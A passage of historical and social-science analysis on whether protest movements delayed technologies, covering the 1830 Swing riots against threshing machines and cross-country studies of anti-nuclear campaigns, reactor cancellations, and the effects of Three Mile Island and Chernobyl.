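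This is a clear case of relocation, though it involves only one man and a small branch of the metal trades. The ban in Troyes is also well documented, and it began a local delay of about ten years. For France as a whole, Horn has shown that owners gave fear of crowds as one of their reasons, but not how much of the generation-long lag was caused by machine-breaking.

### The Swing riots and the parish data

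English farm labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from its husks with a flail, and this work could provide up to half of their winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines. The riots spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking, looting and attacks on officials. Threatening letters bore the signature of an imaginary "Captain Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only a few.

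In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped to cause the riots. Nobody at the time kept a register of the machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. Advertisements for farms for sale or to let usually mentioned a threshing machine if there was one, and manufacturers advertised the names of their customers. The search produced 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Caprettini and Voth added machines mentioned in official surveys of farming and matched all these records to an existing database of riots for 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

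Of the parishes with no recorded machine, 13.6 per cent had a riot, compared with 26.1 per cent of those with at least one. We can't assume that the machines caused the difference. Farmers who feared a riot may have decided not to buy a machine, which would make the machines' effect look smaller than it was. Large farms with many hired hands might have had both more machines and more riots. The count also misses most machines. Labourers attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but Caprettini and Voth had found an advertisement for one in only 36 of those parishes.

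### How the soil instrument works

To deal with these problems they used soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat. British clay tends to hold water and is hard to work, so farmers on heavy clay grew less wheat and had less use for the machines. The clay was there long before anyone invented a threshing machine. If it affected riots only by discouraging machines, comparing clay parishes with the rest is a little like comparing parishes that received machines by lottery.

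The estimate takes three steps:

1. Measure how soil affects machines. A parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, after allowing for population, occupations and location.
2. Measure how soil affects riots. The parish on heavy soil also had about 0.218 fewer riots.
3. Divide the effect on riots by the effect on machines: 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4. This is the estimated number of extra riots for each extra machine.

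The method works only if soil had a real effect on the number of machines and no other route to the riots. The first step passes the usual statistical test for a strong enough instrument. Nobody can prove the second condition, but Caprettini and Voth found that clay had no significant relation to population density, spending on poor relief, the share of land under cereals or, most importantly, unrest before 1830. The condition could still fail because wheat farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so wheat parishes may have suffered more in the bad year of 1830 even where labourers still threshed by hand.

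The figure of 6.4 riots per machine is also far too high to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots and 86 per cent had none. Much of the excess probably comes from machines that the advertisements missed. If the advertisements recorded only about one machine in nine, based on the 36 parishes out of 320, the effect of a single machine falls to about 0.7 riots, which is still substantial.

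Unrest also seems to have depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half, presumably because displaced threshers could leave for factory jobs. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers once kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil instrument was too weak to use within the smaller groups. The results fit the earlier contrast between Lancashire and Somerset, in which resistance to the spinning jenny lasted longer in the region with less alternative work.

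All this is good evidence that a labour-saving machine can provoke a movement, but the soil instrument can't show whether the movement then affected how the machine was deployed.

### Did the riots slow down later adoption?

Voth and Caprettini did address that question in the September 2019 revision of *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), the working paper behind the article. For eight sample years between 1832 and 1853, they counted advertisements mentioning threshing machines or mowing machines, which were by then on sale. They then measured how far each rural parish was from the nearest place where rioters had broken a machine in 1830–1832, leaving out parishes more than 35 kilometres away. A parish at the average distance later adopted 42 per cent more of these machines than a parish where rioters had broken machines. In a similar comparison using patents up to 1843, they found a third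 more inventors in parishes at the average distance.

If the machinery result holds, it is the best quantitative evidence from this period that a protest movement reduced the use of a technology, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

The comparison does not use an instrumental variable. Parishes where labourers broke machines may have differed from their neighbours in ways that also discouraged farmers from mechanising later. The most obvious difference is a surplus of labour. Where many men were out of work in winter, they had more reason to riot, and farmers could hire them so cheaply that a machine saved little. Voth and Caprettini adjusted for population density, the share of people in farming and the number of machines recorded before 1830, but not for wages or winter unemployment after the riots. Without any of these adjustments, the estimate for machines is about half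 as large and just short of statistical significance at the usual level.

An instrumental variable for the riots themselves would be hard to find. Distance from Elham, the Kent village where they began, would be a doubtful choice. Unrest did spread from one place to the next, but parishes near Elham were also close to London and its grain market, which could have affected farmers' purchases directly.

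The advertisements may also undercount machines, because a farmer who had received a letter from Captain Swing might have kept his machine and stopped mentioning it in the newspaper. Advertisements for farms list machines that farmers already owned as well as new ones. A machine smashed in 1830 could not appear in an advertisement in 1835, so part of the shortfall may be machines destroyed in the riots themselves. The numbers are also small, with about six recorded machines for every hundred parishes in the sample of 6,500.

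The patent result is even harder to interpret. It covers inventions of every kind, and it isn't obvious why attacks on threshing machines would discourage someone from patenting a lock or a dye. Inventors may have preferred to live in more prosperous districts, which had fewer riots.

Neither result appears in the abstract or main text of the article that Caprettini and Voth published in 2020. The working paper ends with the claim that unrest could slow adoption and innovation for decades, but the article's ending does not include it. Caprettini and Voth may have cut it for length, since the journal specialises in short papers, so the omission doesn't show that the finding was wrong. But citations of the 42 per cent figure should make clear that it comes from a working paper.

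### When threshing was mechanised after all

Historians had reached a similar conclusion without statistics. Hobsbawm thought the labourers of 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers of all because the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale", although the labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won. Horn writes that in most of southern England the machines did not come back in similar numbers for at least a generation.

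Threshing machines did eventually come back. According to Collins's *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, machines threshed all but a small fraction of British corn by the 1880s. Unlike with reactors, the maximum possible use is known here, because farmers could not thresh more than the whole harvest by machine. For the country as a whole, the Swing riots therefore at most delayed the machines' adoption.

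The length of the delay is uncertain. The south was well behind the north before the riots began, so we can't attribute the whole gap between them to Captain Swing. Threshing machines were already general in northern Northumberland by 1797, according to a contemporary description cited in *The Threshing Machine*, and Collins found them on most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland by 1815. Collins also dates a faster spread of the machines from about 1835, only five years after the riots, so the national delay could have been as short as five years. He links the faster spread to growing demand for farm labour and, after 1850, to workers leaving the countryside. The shortfall that Voth and Caprettini found in affected districts, if it is real, lasted for some part of the two decades to 1853. Both could be true if the machines spread quickly in general but slowly near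 the places where labourers had broken them.

It is also uncertain how much of the delay the labourers caused, because many farmers did not mind losing their machines. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported in 1830 that where crowds had not destroyed the machinery, farmers had put it outside for them to destroy. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates who were advising farmers to stop using threshing machines. After the riots, Collins writes, many farmers laid their machines aside to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to.

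The poor law helps explain this reluctance. Each parish taxed its own property to support people without work, so a farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine passed some of the cost of supporting them on to his neighbours. Suppose a parish has four farmers who share this tax equally. Each machine costs a farmer £15 a winter and saves him £30 in wages, but adds £20 to the parish's spending on relief. If only one farmer uses a machine, he gains £10, because he pays just £5 of the extra relief. If all four use machines, each pays £20 in extra relief and is £5 worse off than if none did. Yet no farmer gains by giving up his machine alone, because he would still be paying to support the men his neighbours had dismissed.

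In a parish like this, a riot could make all the farmers stop using their machines at once, which they could not easily arrange themselves. Some parishes had tried to do the same by paying farmers to keep using the flail. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to tell how much of the outcome was due to the labourers and how much to their employers' own dislike of the machines, but he pointed out that the labourers had acted first. On the farmers' reasoning, the riots and the dislike were probably both necessary. Farmers who wanted to keep their machines would have had less reason to give way, and most farmers would have kept using theirs if there had been no riots.

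The riots also influenced how farmers used the machines that returned. Collins found employers still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. Many at first threshed only their wheat by machine and left the barley for men with flails, to provide some winter work. In the 1840s some tried small machines that labourers turned by hand, perhaps for the same reason. The labourers obtained these modest changes without any written agreement, and the changes lasted longer than the wage rises.

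## Anti-nuclear campaigns compared across countries

Researchers studying the movements against nuclear power have mostly compared countries, because a small number of people, usually ministers and the managers of a few utilities, decide how many reactors a country will have. Economists studying threshing machines could compare thousands of English parishes because each farmer decided for himself whether to use one. The years before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 are the most useful to study, because afterwards it is hard to separate a movement's influence from the accident's.

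### Kitschelt's four countries

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt placed one country in each combination of his two dimensions, how open a state is to outsiders' demands and how strong it is in carrying out policy. Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, summarises what he expected opponents to win in each:

- Sweden (open and strong): both a say in decisions and changes in policy.
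- United States (open and weak): a say, but little new policy.
- France (closed and strong): neither, so they start to demand changes to the political system itself, for example by founding green parties.
- West Germany (closed and weak): as few formal concessions as in France, though the state has trouble carrying out its own plans.

Kitschelt concluded that France kept to its nuclear programme, while Sweden and West Germany retreated from an all-out, long-term commitment. In the United States and West Germany, opponents achieved most by slowing construction. He also found that the student movements of the late 1960s, like the anti-nuclear movements, had been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden and the United States. This suggests that the style of protest depended more on the political system than on anything particular to reactors.

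After the Socialists won power in France in 1981, the government allowed local referendums on nuclear projects. According to Kitschelt, these gave local voters less power than they seemed to, because regional bodies could overrule the results, and the government and the electric utility threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

He considered one rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power where the country's energy companies are weak. France had no oil industry to match America's, so its government had more reason to support reactors. But West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy companies and didn't follow the French example.

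The scheme is hard to test with only one country of each type. France and Sweden differed in many ways, any of which might explain why their programmes turned out differently. Honda adds that fixed institutions cannot explain changes over time. Koopmans and Duyvendak point out in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact* (1995) that the French movement mobilised more people than any other in Europe in the late 1970s, but had almost disappeared by the end of the 1980s. French institutions had hardly changed over that period. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of the American, French and West German movements, likewise concludes that the concept of political opportunity is too simple to explain how varied the movements were.

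### Counting the reactors that nobody built

To compare more countries, researchers need a common measure of what opponents achieved. The share of a country's electricity that comes from nuclear power can be misleading, because a low share may only mean that the country never wanted much nuclear power. Switzerland got 37 per cent of its electricity from reactors and Canada 12 per cent, but Kolb considers the Swiss movement far more successful because Switzerland had intended to build many more reactors than it did, whereas Canada built all it had planned.

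Some researchers have estimated the effect of anti-nuclear movements by comparing the nuclear capacity a country built with the capacity in an official forecast. The result depends heavily on the date of the forecast. Switzerland ended up with 48 per cent less capacity than forecasters expected in 1974, but 19 per cent more than they expected in 1977. By 1977 the Swiss movement had already had some success, and the forecasters had allowed for that. Japan built 89 per cent more than the 1974 forecast but 37 per cent less than the 1977 one, because it expanded its plans after the 1973 oil crisis.

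In the 2006 draft of *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb instead went through the industry's yearbook and trade magazine and counted individual reactors. His measure, nuclear program deviation, is:

deviation = 100 × prevented units / intended units

Prevented units are reactors that a country planned but never finished, or that it stopped building or running, before Chernobyl. Intended units are prevented units plus the reactors that operated. A country that carried out its whole programme scores 0, and one that ended up with no nuclear power scores 100. Kolb counts a reactor as built if it ran and later closed for purely technical or economic reasons.

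Kolb's deviation score measures the whole shortfall in a country's planned reactors, whatever caused it. If a country intended to have 10 reactors and 4 never ran, its deviation is 40 per cent, which is the score Kolb gives the United States. If utilities would have dropped three of those four without any protest, because demand for electricity was growing slowly, the movement prevented only 10 per cent of the planned reactors, but the deviation is still 40 per cent. The movement's share could also lie between those figures if slow demand led utilities to drop only the reactors that protesters had already delayed.

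Kolb does not seem to have treated every country the same way. He gives France a score of 0, although its government cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany. He also gives Britain 0. Koopmans and Duyvendak report that nuclear power supplied 19 per cent of British electricity in 1988, against the 43 per cent planned in 1974, but they attribute the shortfall to problems within the industry. Kolb may have left out such losses because he thought protest had not caused them. He gives the United States 40, although its cancellations had economic causes, because he traces those causes partly to protest.

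The table gives Kolb's scores. Mobilisation combines local resistance with mass protest. Elite conflict runs from 0, when all the parties agree that nuclear power is needed, to 3, when at least one major party opposes new reactors or wants to abandon nuclear power. The last column is the percentage of people against nuclear power minus the percentage in favour, mostly from polls between 1978 and 1984.

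| Country | Deviation (%) | Mobilisation (0–8) | Elite conflict (0–3) | Open institutions (0–12) | Net public opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 100 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Denmark | 100 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Ireland | 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Luxembourg | 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Norway | 100 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Netherlands | 60 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Switzerland | 44 | 7 | 2 | 10 | −1 |
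| United States | 40 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Spain | 39 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| West Germany | 34 | 8 | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| Italy | 25 | 3 | 2 | 7 | −4 |
| Finland | 20 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Sweden | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Belgium | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Canada | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| France | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | −14 |
| Japan | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −27 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −13 |

Kitschelt's scheme fits France well but Sweden badly. He expected the largest policy changes in Sweden, but Kolb finds that only 8 per cent of the Swedish programme was prevented. Kitschelt and Kolb may be measuring different things. Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, and a promise to give it up eventually would not reduce the number of reactors running in 1986.

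### What went with success

Kolb measured how closely each factor went with deviation using a rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b. It relies only on the order of the countries, so it doesn't matter whether a mobilisation score of 8 is really twice as much as 4. With eighteen countries there are 153 possible pairs. A pair agrees if the country with more elite conflict also prevented more of its programme, and disagrees if that country prevented less. The formula is:

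tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − X)(N − Y))

C is the number of pairs that agree, D the number that disagree and N the total number of pairs. X is the number of pairs with equal scores on the factor, and Y the number with equal deviation. For elite conflict, 90 pairs agree, 13 disagree, 40 have equal conflict scores and 20 have equal deviation. This gives 77 / √(113 × 133), or 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relationship.

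Kolb ran the calculation for all eighteen countries, and again without Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where the movement was trying to prevent a first nuclear programme. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Factor | 18 countries | 14 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Elite conflict | 0.63* | 0.59* |
| Public opposition | 0.57* | 0.43* |
| Strength of mobilisation | 0.34 | 0.37 |
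| Open institutions | 0.11 | 0.51* |
| Population | −0.58* | −0.20 |
| Dependence on imported energy | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| Electoral volatility | 0.01 | −0.20 |

Movements did best where politicians disagreed about nuclear power and where the public opposed it. The two tended to occur together (correlation 0.49), so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Stronger movements were not reliably more successful. France and West Germany both have the top mobilisation score of 8, but the French movement prevented nothing by Kolb's count. The Dutch movement scores only 3, yet the Netherlands gave up 60 per cent of its nuclear programme. Kolb concludes that a movement needs some minimum strength, since the weakest movements all achieved little, but that political conditions matter more above that minimum.

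This result depends heavily on France. If we leave France out, the correlation between mobilisation and deviation, using Kolb's scores, rises from 0.34 to about 0.48 and becomes statistically significant. France shows that a very large movement can fail completely, but the eighteen countries don't show that mobilisation makes no difference elsewhere.

Movements did much better where the country had no nuclear power yet. All four that set out to prevent a first programme succeeded, and the correlation between having this goal and deviation is 0.60. Kolb attributes this to sunk costs, the money already spent. A government that has built nothing loses little by changing its mind, whereas one with reactors has an industry to protect. However, sunk costs didn't always stop a government from changing course. In Spain, the Socialist government elected in 1982 suspended work on five plants that had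 accounted for 18.5 per cent of that year's fixed investment in the nuclear sector.

The measure also favours countries with small plans. A country that plans one reactor can score only 0 or 100, while opponents in a country with dozens would have to stop every one to score 100. Denmark's plans began with a single reactor and Ireland's with one plant at Carnsore Point. This could partly explain why campaigns appear more successful at preventing a first programme than at ending an existing one, and why they appear more successful in small countries. Kolb rejects population as a cause because its correlation with success largely disappears when he removes the four countries without reactors.

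Open institutions, by contrast, mattered only in the fourteen countries. If a government has not yet started, opponents may persuade it not to, without needing courts or a federal system to obstruct it. Once a government is committed to nuclear power, Kolb argues, opponents have to interfere with licensing and construction, and open institutions give them more opportunities to do so. In the fourteen countries, mobilisation multiplied by openness correlates with deviation slightly better than openness alone does (0.56 against 0.51), which is some evidence that strong movements used those opportunities.

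Energy supply is another plausible rival cause. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, countries with their own oil or gas, such as the Netherlands, planned small nuclear programmes and were more willing to listen to critics. This may be true of the Netherlands and Norway, but in general Kolb found almost no relationship between reliance on imported energy and deviation. Denmark gave up nuclear power although it depended more on imported energy than any of the other seven countries Koopmans and Duyvendak compared.

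### How far to trust the correlations

Eighteen countries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. The four countries with no reactors also had small populations, more public opposition and more elite conflict. Kolb compares factors two at a time, so the correlation for one may include the effect of another. Removing these four countries helps, but with fourteen left, a single case can change the result. Leaving out Austria as well raises the correlation for open institutions from 0.51 to 0.66.

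Kolb assigned many of the scores himself, using histories that reported which side had won, so he knew the outcomes when he scored. Small changes in these scores affect the results. His appendix gives Norway 2 for elite conflict, but the published correlation of 0.63 is reproduced only if Norway scores 3. With a score of 2, the correlation is 0.57. The conclusion holds with either score, but the second decimal place means very little.

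Elite conflict is also hard to separate from the outcome it is supposed to explain. A country scores 3 if a major party opposes new reactors, and if that party forms the government, it is likely to cancel them. This is roughly what happened in Spain. The correlation is therefore less useful for explaining why reactors were cancelled than for showing how far opposition had already spread among people with the power to cancel them. Kolb also gives each country one score for the whole period from 1973 to 1986, so parties may have turned against nuclear power after a programme was in trouble.

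The public opinion data have a similar problem. Most of the polls date from 1978 or later, but Denmark had already dropped the nuclear part of its programme in 1976. Austria's score comes from the 1978 referendum that stopped its only reactor, so the supposed cause and the effect are the same vote.

Researchers also disagree about which countries belong in the comparison. Koopmans and Duyvendak leave out Ireland and Luxembourg, saying neither ever planned a nuclear plant, while Kolb gives both a score of 100. Kolb has the better case on Ireland, where the state electricity board began detailed planning for a plant at Carnsore Point in 1973 and the government urged it to go ahead in 1977.

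Finally, Kolb was not a detached observer, since the address on his draft is that of the Bewegungsstiftung, a German foundation that funds protest movements. This doesn't make his figures wrong, and his conclusion that political conditions matter more than a movement's strength is hardly flattering to protesters. But someone else should have scored the countries without knowing the outcomes, and nobody seems to have done so.

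In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, Giugni and Yamasaki (2009) followed the conflict over nuclear power in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. They divided it into eight episodes, four with much protest and four with little, and found that policy changed after one of each kind. Looking at ecology and peace movements as well, they conclude that protest had most effect when it coincided with powerful allies and favourable public opinion. Kolb thinks it more likely that protest first helped to create those conditions. Giugni and Yamasaki's evidence isn't decisive either, because they measured nuclear policy by how much nuclear electricity a country produced, which can keep rising for years after a government stops approving reactors, as plants already under construction come into use.

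### Occupations, lawsuits and demonstrations

Opponents regularly occupied sites or used other disruptive tactics in France, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, the United States and West Germany. Kolb judges that the disruption became large enough to cause a political crisis only in France and West Germany, and to a lesser degree in Switzerland. The disruption brought some success in West Germany and Switzerland but none in France.

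Opponents did not need to occupy building sites in the countries where they did best. The governments of Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway responded before the conflict reached that point. If we simply compared countries with and without occupations, occupations would appear to reduce a movement's chances. More likely, people occupy sites when milder methods have failed. For the same reason, we can't tell from these countries whether an occupation in Denmark would have worked faster or ruined the movement's popularity.

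At Wyhl, protesters combined their occupation with litigation. Opponents had challenged the reactor's construction permit in court, which would normally have suspended work. The licensing authority got round this by declaring that construction had to start immediately, saying the region would otherwise run short of electricity. In March 1975, soon after the occupation began, the administrative court in Freiburg cancelled the authority's order because it did not believe a delay would cause a shortage. The campaign won only a moratorium that year, but it eventually stopped the plant from being built.

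The occupation and the court ruling both stopped work at Wyhl, and the evidence doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. The court might have ruled the same way if nobody had occupied the site. But the occupation kept the builders out while the case continued and made the dispute known well beyond the region. French activists had provided the example for the occupation and crossed the border to take part, as Koopmans and Duyvendak note. French protesters achieved much less against nearby reactors in their own country.

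The effect on the national programme came later and was larger. Courts suspended work on four other West German reactors in 1977, including Brokdorf. That December the federal government adopted an energy programme that required proof of safe waste disposal before approving more nuclear capacity. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. This gap began before the waste rule, so the rule can't have started it, though it may well have prolonged it. Almost all the projects begun before 1975–77 were eventually finished, but companies started and completed only three more. The movement therefore appears to have reduced future building much more than it affected reactors already under way. Slower growth in demand would have produced the same pattern, since it too affects plans more than half-built plants.

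Litigation is harder to compare across countries, because researchers have studied it systematically only in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, one of these studies, finds considerable litigation in all of these countries except Sweden, so the number of lawsuits does not explain why they achieved so much less in France. French groups challenged more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981. In one of the few cases they won, a higher court reversed the decision within months. In Denmark and Ireland, opponents had almost nothing to challenge in court, because neither government had yet authorised a plant.

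All eighteen movements used leaflets, rallies or marches to influence public opinion. In several countries where the movement succeeded, its immediate demand was only for more time or discussion. The Danish campaign organisation OOA asked for a public debate before any decision, and parliament agreed to wait and run an information campaign. In the Netherlands, supporters of nuclear power backed a national debate because they hoped it would calm the opposition. A new coalition withdrew the plans for three reactors in 1981, before the debate took place.

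Ireland followed a similar course. Low electricity demand had already interrupted the plans for Carnsore Point until 1976. In August 1978 about 15,000 people attended an anti-nuclear festival near the site, and that year the government promised a public inquiry, hoping to defuse the opposition. In May 1980 the main opposition party, Fine Gael, withdrew its commitment to nuclear power. The energy minister postponed the plant the same month, and no government revived it. In all three countries, politicians granted what looked like a delay, and it became permanent. Without committing them to a decision, the delay gave them time to see that demand was lower than expected or that going ahead would lose them votes.

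### Zwentendorf and Plogoff

Austria had finished its reactor at Zwentendorf by 1978. The governing Social Democrats called a referendum on starting it up and expected to win, but voters rejected the plan by 50.47 to 49.53 per cent and the plant never operated. Austria scores 100 on Kolb's measure, although its political institutions were fairly closed and its anti-nuclear movement was only moderately strong.

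Austria would have had a working nuclear power station if about one voter in two hundred had changed sides. Kolb calls the result "sort of an accident" and thinks the movement would probably have lost if most leaders of the conservative opposition, including its chairman, had not argued for a No vote. Their party took no official position. The result was so close that many things could each have decided it, and the movement probably did, since it only had to persuade a tiny fraction of voters. But its opponents in government gave it the opportunity, and its conservative allies may have wanted mainly to embarrass the government.

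Zwentendorf also shows that a plant may never open even after money has been spent on it. Because Austria had only one reactor, a single vote stopped the entire programme. An equally narrow win at one site in France would have left the rest of the French programme untouched.

Local people at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany, persistently resisted a planned nuclear plant, and the newly elected government of François Mitterrand cancelled the reactors in June 1981. France barely reduced its overall programme, and Kolb attributes the small cut to forecasts of excess capacity rather than to protest. By 1988 nuclear power supplied 70 per cent of French electricity, slightly more than the 68 per cent planned in 1974.

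Whether Plogoff counts as a success therefore depends on whether we measure local or national effects. The movement, helped by a change of government, kept reactors out of one place, which is what people living there wanted. But the rest of the programme supplied at least as much electricity as planners had intended. The utility may have made up for Plogoff by building or running more reactors elsewhere, in which case the protest only moved nuclear generation to other sites. If the utility no longer needed the Plogoff reactors, the protest only determined which surplus site it gave up.

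It is easy to miss such local victories when comparing countries, or to exaggerate them in the history of a single campaign. Kitschelt mentions several site features that predicted early protest well, including whether the site already had polluting industry and whether the community was paid to accept a plant. If companies avoided sites where they expected protest, opponents may have influenced where reactors were built without reducing their number.

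### Did opinion lead or follow?

Kolb treats public opposition as a condition that helped movements win. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue instead that public opinion was mainly a result of whether movements won. In their view, political opportunities allowed some movements to stop reactors, and people then came to see nuclear power as a problem. Where the reactors went ahead anyway, people got used to them.

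Koopmans and Duyvendak compare polls from 1978 and 1987 in eight countries. In 1978, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by 12 percentage points in Belgium and 2 in France, yet both countries went on to produce a larger share of their electricity from reactors than planned. Supporters led by 24 points in Italy and 3 in Denmark, yet neither country was using nuclear power by 1988. The two researchers argue that if governments had simply followed public opinion, Belgium and France would have cut back and Italy and Denmark would have built reactors. By 1987, opponents led by 46 points in Italy and 49 in Denmark, while supporters led in France.

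The argument gives good reason to doubt that hostile opinion is enough to stop a programme. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison, concludes that neither critical opinion nor large protests are enough. The argument is less convincing as evidence that a movement's success changed opinion. The 1987 polls followed Chernobyl, which could have turned Italians and Danes against nuclear power whatever their movements had achieved. Britain had the third-largest shift, 33 points towards the opponents, although its movement was weak and had little to do with the cuts in the British programme.

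Countries also differ in whether public opinion turned against nuclear power before or after the government changed its policy. The Danish prime minister saw polls showing strong opposition in 1976, before his government dropped its plans, so the small majority in favour in 1978 may reflect a temporary change or a differently worded question. The two series of Danish polls that Kolb uses also differ widely. In Spain, a majority already opposed nuclear power before the Socialists came to office and imposed a moratorium. In Ireland, a majority favoured it in 1978 and opposed it by 1982, but the government postponed its plant in 1980. Kolb estimates opinion in 1980 by drawing a straight line between the two polls, which assumes that opinion had begun to shift before the postponement.

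A movement's success may affect how many people protest, as well as public opinion. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted participants in anti-nuclear protests between 1975 and 1989, and found about 26,000 per million inhabitants in West Germany, 24,000 in Switzerland, 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. Participation was highest where movements had partly succeeded. The French movement collapsed after the Socialists disappointed it, and the Dutch one lost momentum after blocking the new reactors, because closing the two existing ones was much harder.

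If that is right, it helps explain why Kolb found only a weak relationship between mobilisation and success. Movements that win early have less reason to keep marching, so their protest totals stay low, while those facing a reluctant government may keep growing for years. Comparing totals would underestimate what protest achieved in the countries that gave way first. Researchers would need to know how many people were protesting just before each decision, but Kolb gives only a single score for each country.

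## Accidents, costs and later reversals in nuclear power

Kolb's scores measure the whole shortfall in each country's planned reactors up to 1986, and protest can explain only part of it. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, growth in electricity demand slowed, interest rates rose, reactors became more expensive to build, and two reactors had serious accidents. The dates help show which of these changes and accidents could have caused the fall in reactor building.

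### The decline before Three Mile Island

American utilities were already cancelling reactors when one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Forty per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey 2013, *Three Mile Island*). Utilities placed their last order of the period in 1978, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). Worldwide, new reactor construction began to fall in 1975 (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues 2020, *Nuclear Power Worldwide*). Poberejsky, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argues instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet.

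Slower growth in demand is the strongest rival explanation. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and by about 3 per cent after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Over ten years, 7 per cent growth nearly doubles demand, while 3 per cent adds only about a third. A utility that had planned for 7 per cent and got 3 per cent needed little more than a third of the extra capacity it had expected to build. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than their peak demand requires. By Koomey and Hultman's figures, this reserve rose to 27 per cent in 1974 and stayed between 30 and 41 per cent from 1975 to 1984.

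Official forecasts were even less accurate. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have met that year's electricity use, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, which hurt reactors more than power stations that were cheaper and quicker to build. The industry also caused some of its own problems. Koomey and Hultman note that builders started work on many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, and that costs were rising quickly well before 1979.

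This evidence counts against the accident as the main cause, but it counts less against the movement, which was also active before 1979. Slow growth in demand can't explain everything, because it reduces the need for every kind of power station. A utility with too many plants on order still had to choose which to cancel, and protest could have influenced that choice even if it didn't affect how many were cancelled.

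### What the accidents changed

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island affected reactors already under construction. The shortest construction time was about five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972, but it rose sharply for plants begun in 1973 and 1974. Koomey and Hultman suggest that these later plants were far enough along in 1979 for new safety rules to force expensive alterations. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45 per cent of the capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*.

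The Three Mile Island accident also gave opponents a new way to stop a plant, because federal regulators then required an emergency plan for the area around each reactor. The county and the state refused to take part in a plan for Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, and the plant never operated commercially. Lanouette reports in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* that it took twelve years and $4.2 billion to build. Local opponents could hardly have won this way without the new rule, but the rule didn't stop plants whose neighbours cooperated.

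Most of the fall in reactor openings after Chernobyl can't be due to the accident. In the fifteen years before it, about twenty new reactors a year came into operation around the world. Five years after it, the average was four. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) gives an average construction time of 91 months, or about seven and a half years, for reactors worldwide, so work on a typical reactor that opened in 1991 would have begun in 1983 or 1984. Chernobyl could reduce openings that quickly only if governments or utilities abandoned plants they were already building. Some did, but the main reason so few reactors opened around 1990 is that companies had started so few in the early 1980s.

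Chernobyl's effect on politics was faster. In Finland the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 per cent, and the share with a negative view rose from 32 to 44 per cent. In Sweden fallout varied with the rain, so researchers can compare similar areas that received different amounts. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, found that, after allowing for voters' views of nuclear power before the accident, areas with more fallout voted more for the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. This is good evidence that an accident can win votes for a movement's political allies, but not that those votes closed any reactors.

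### Democracies and fossil fuel interests

In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) give Chernobyl a much larger role. They argue that coal, oil and gas interests used public fear of another accident to turn democratic governments against nuclear power. They begin with 34 countries that have built nuclear plants and compare yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident. The table gives the average change in that growth, in reactors per country.

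| What the estimate allows for | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| The same, plus national income | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
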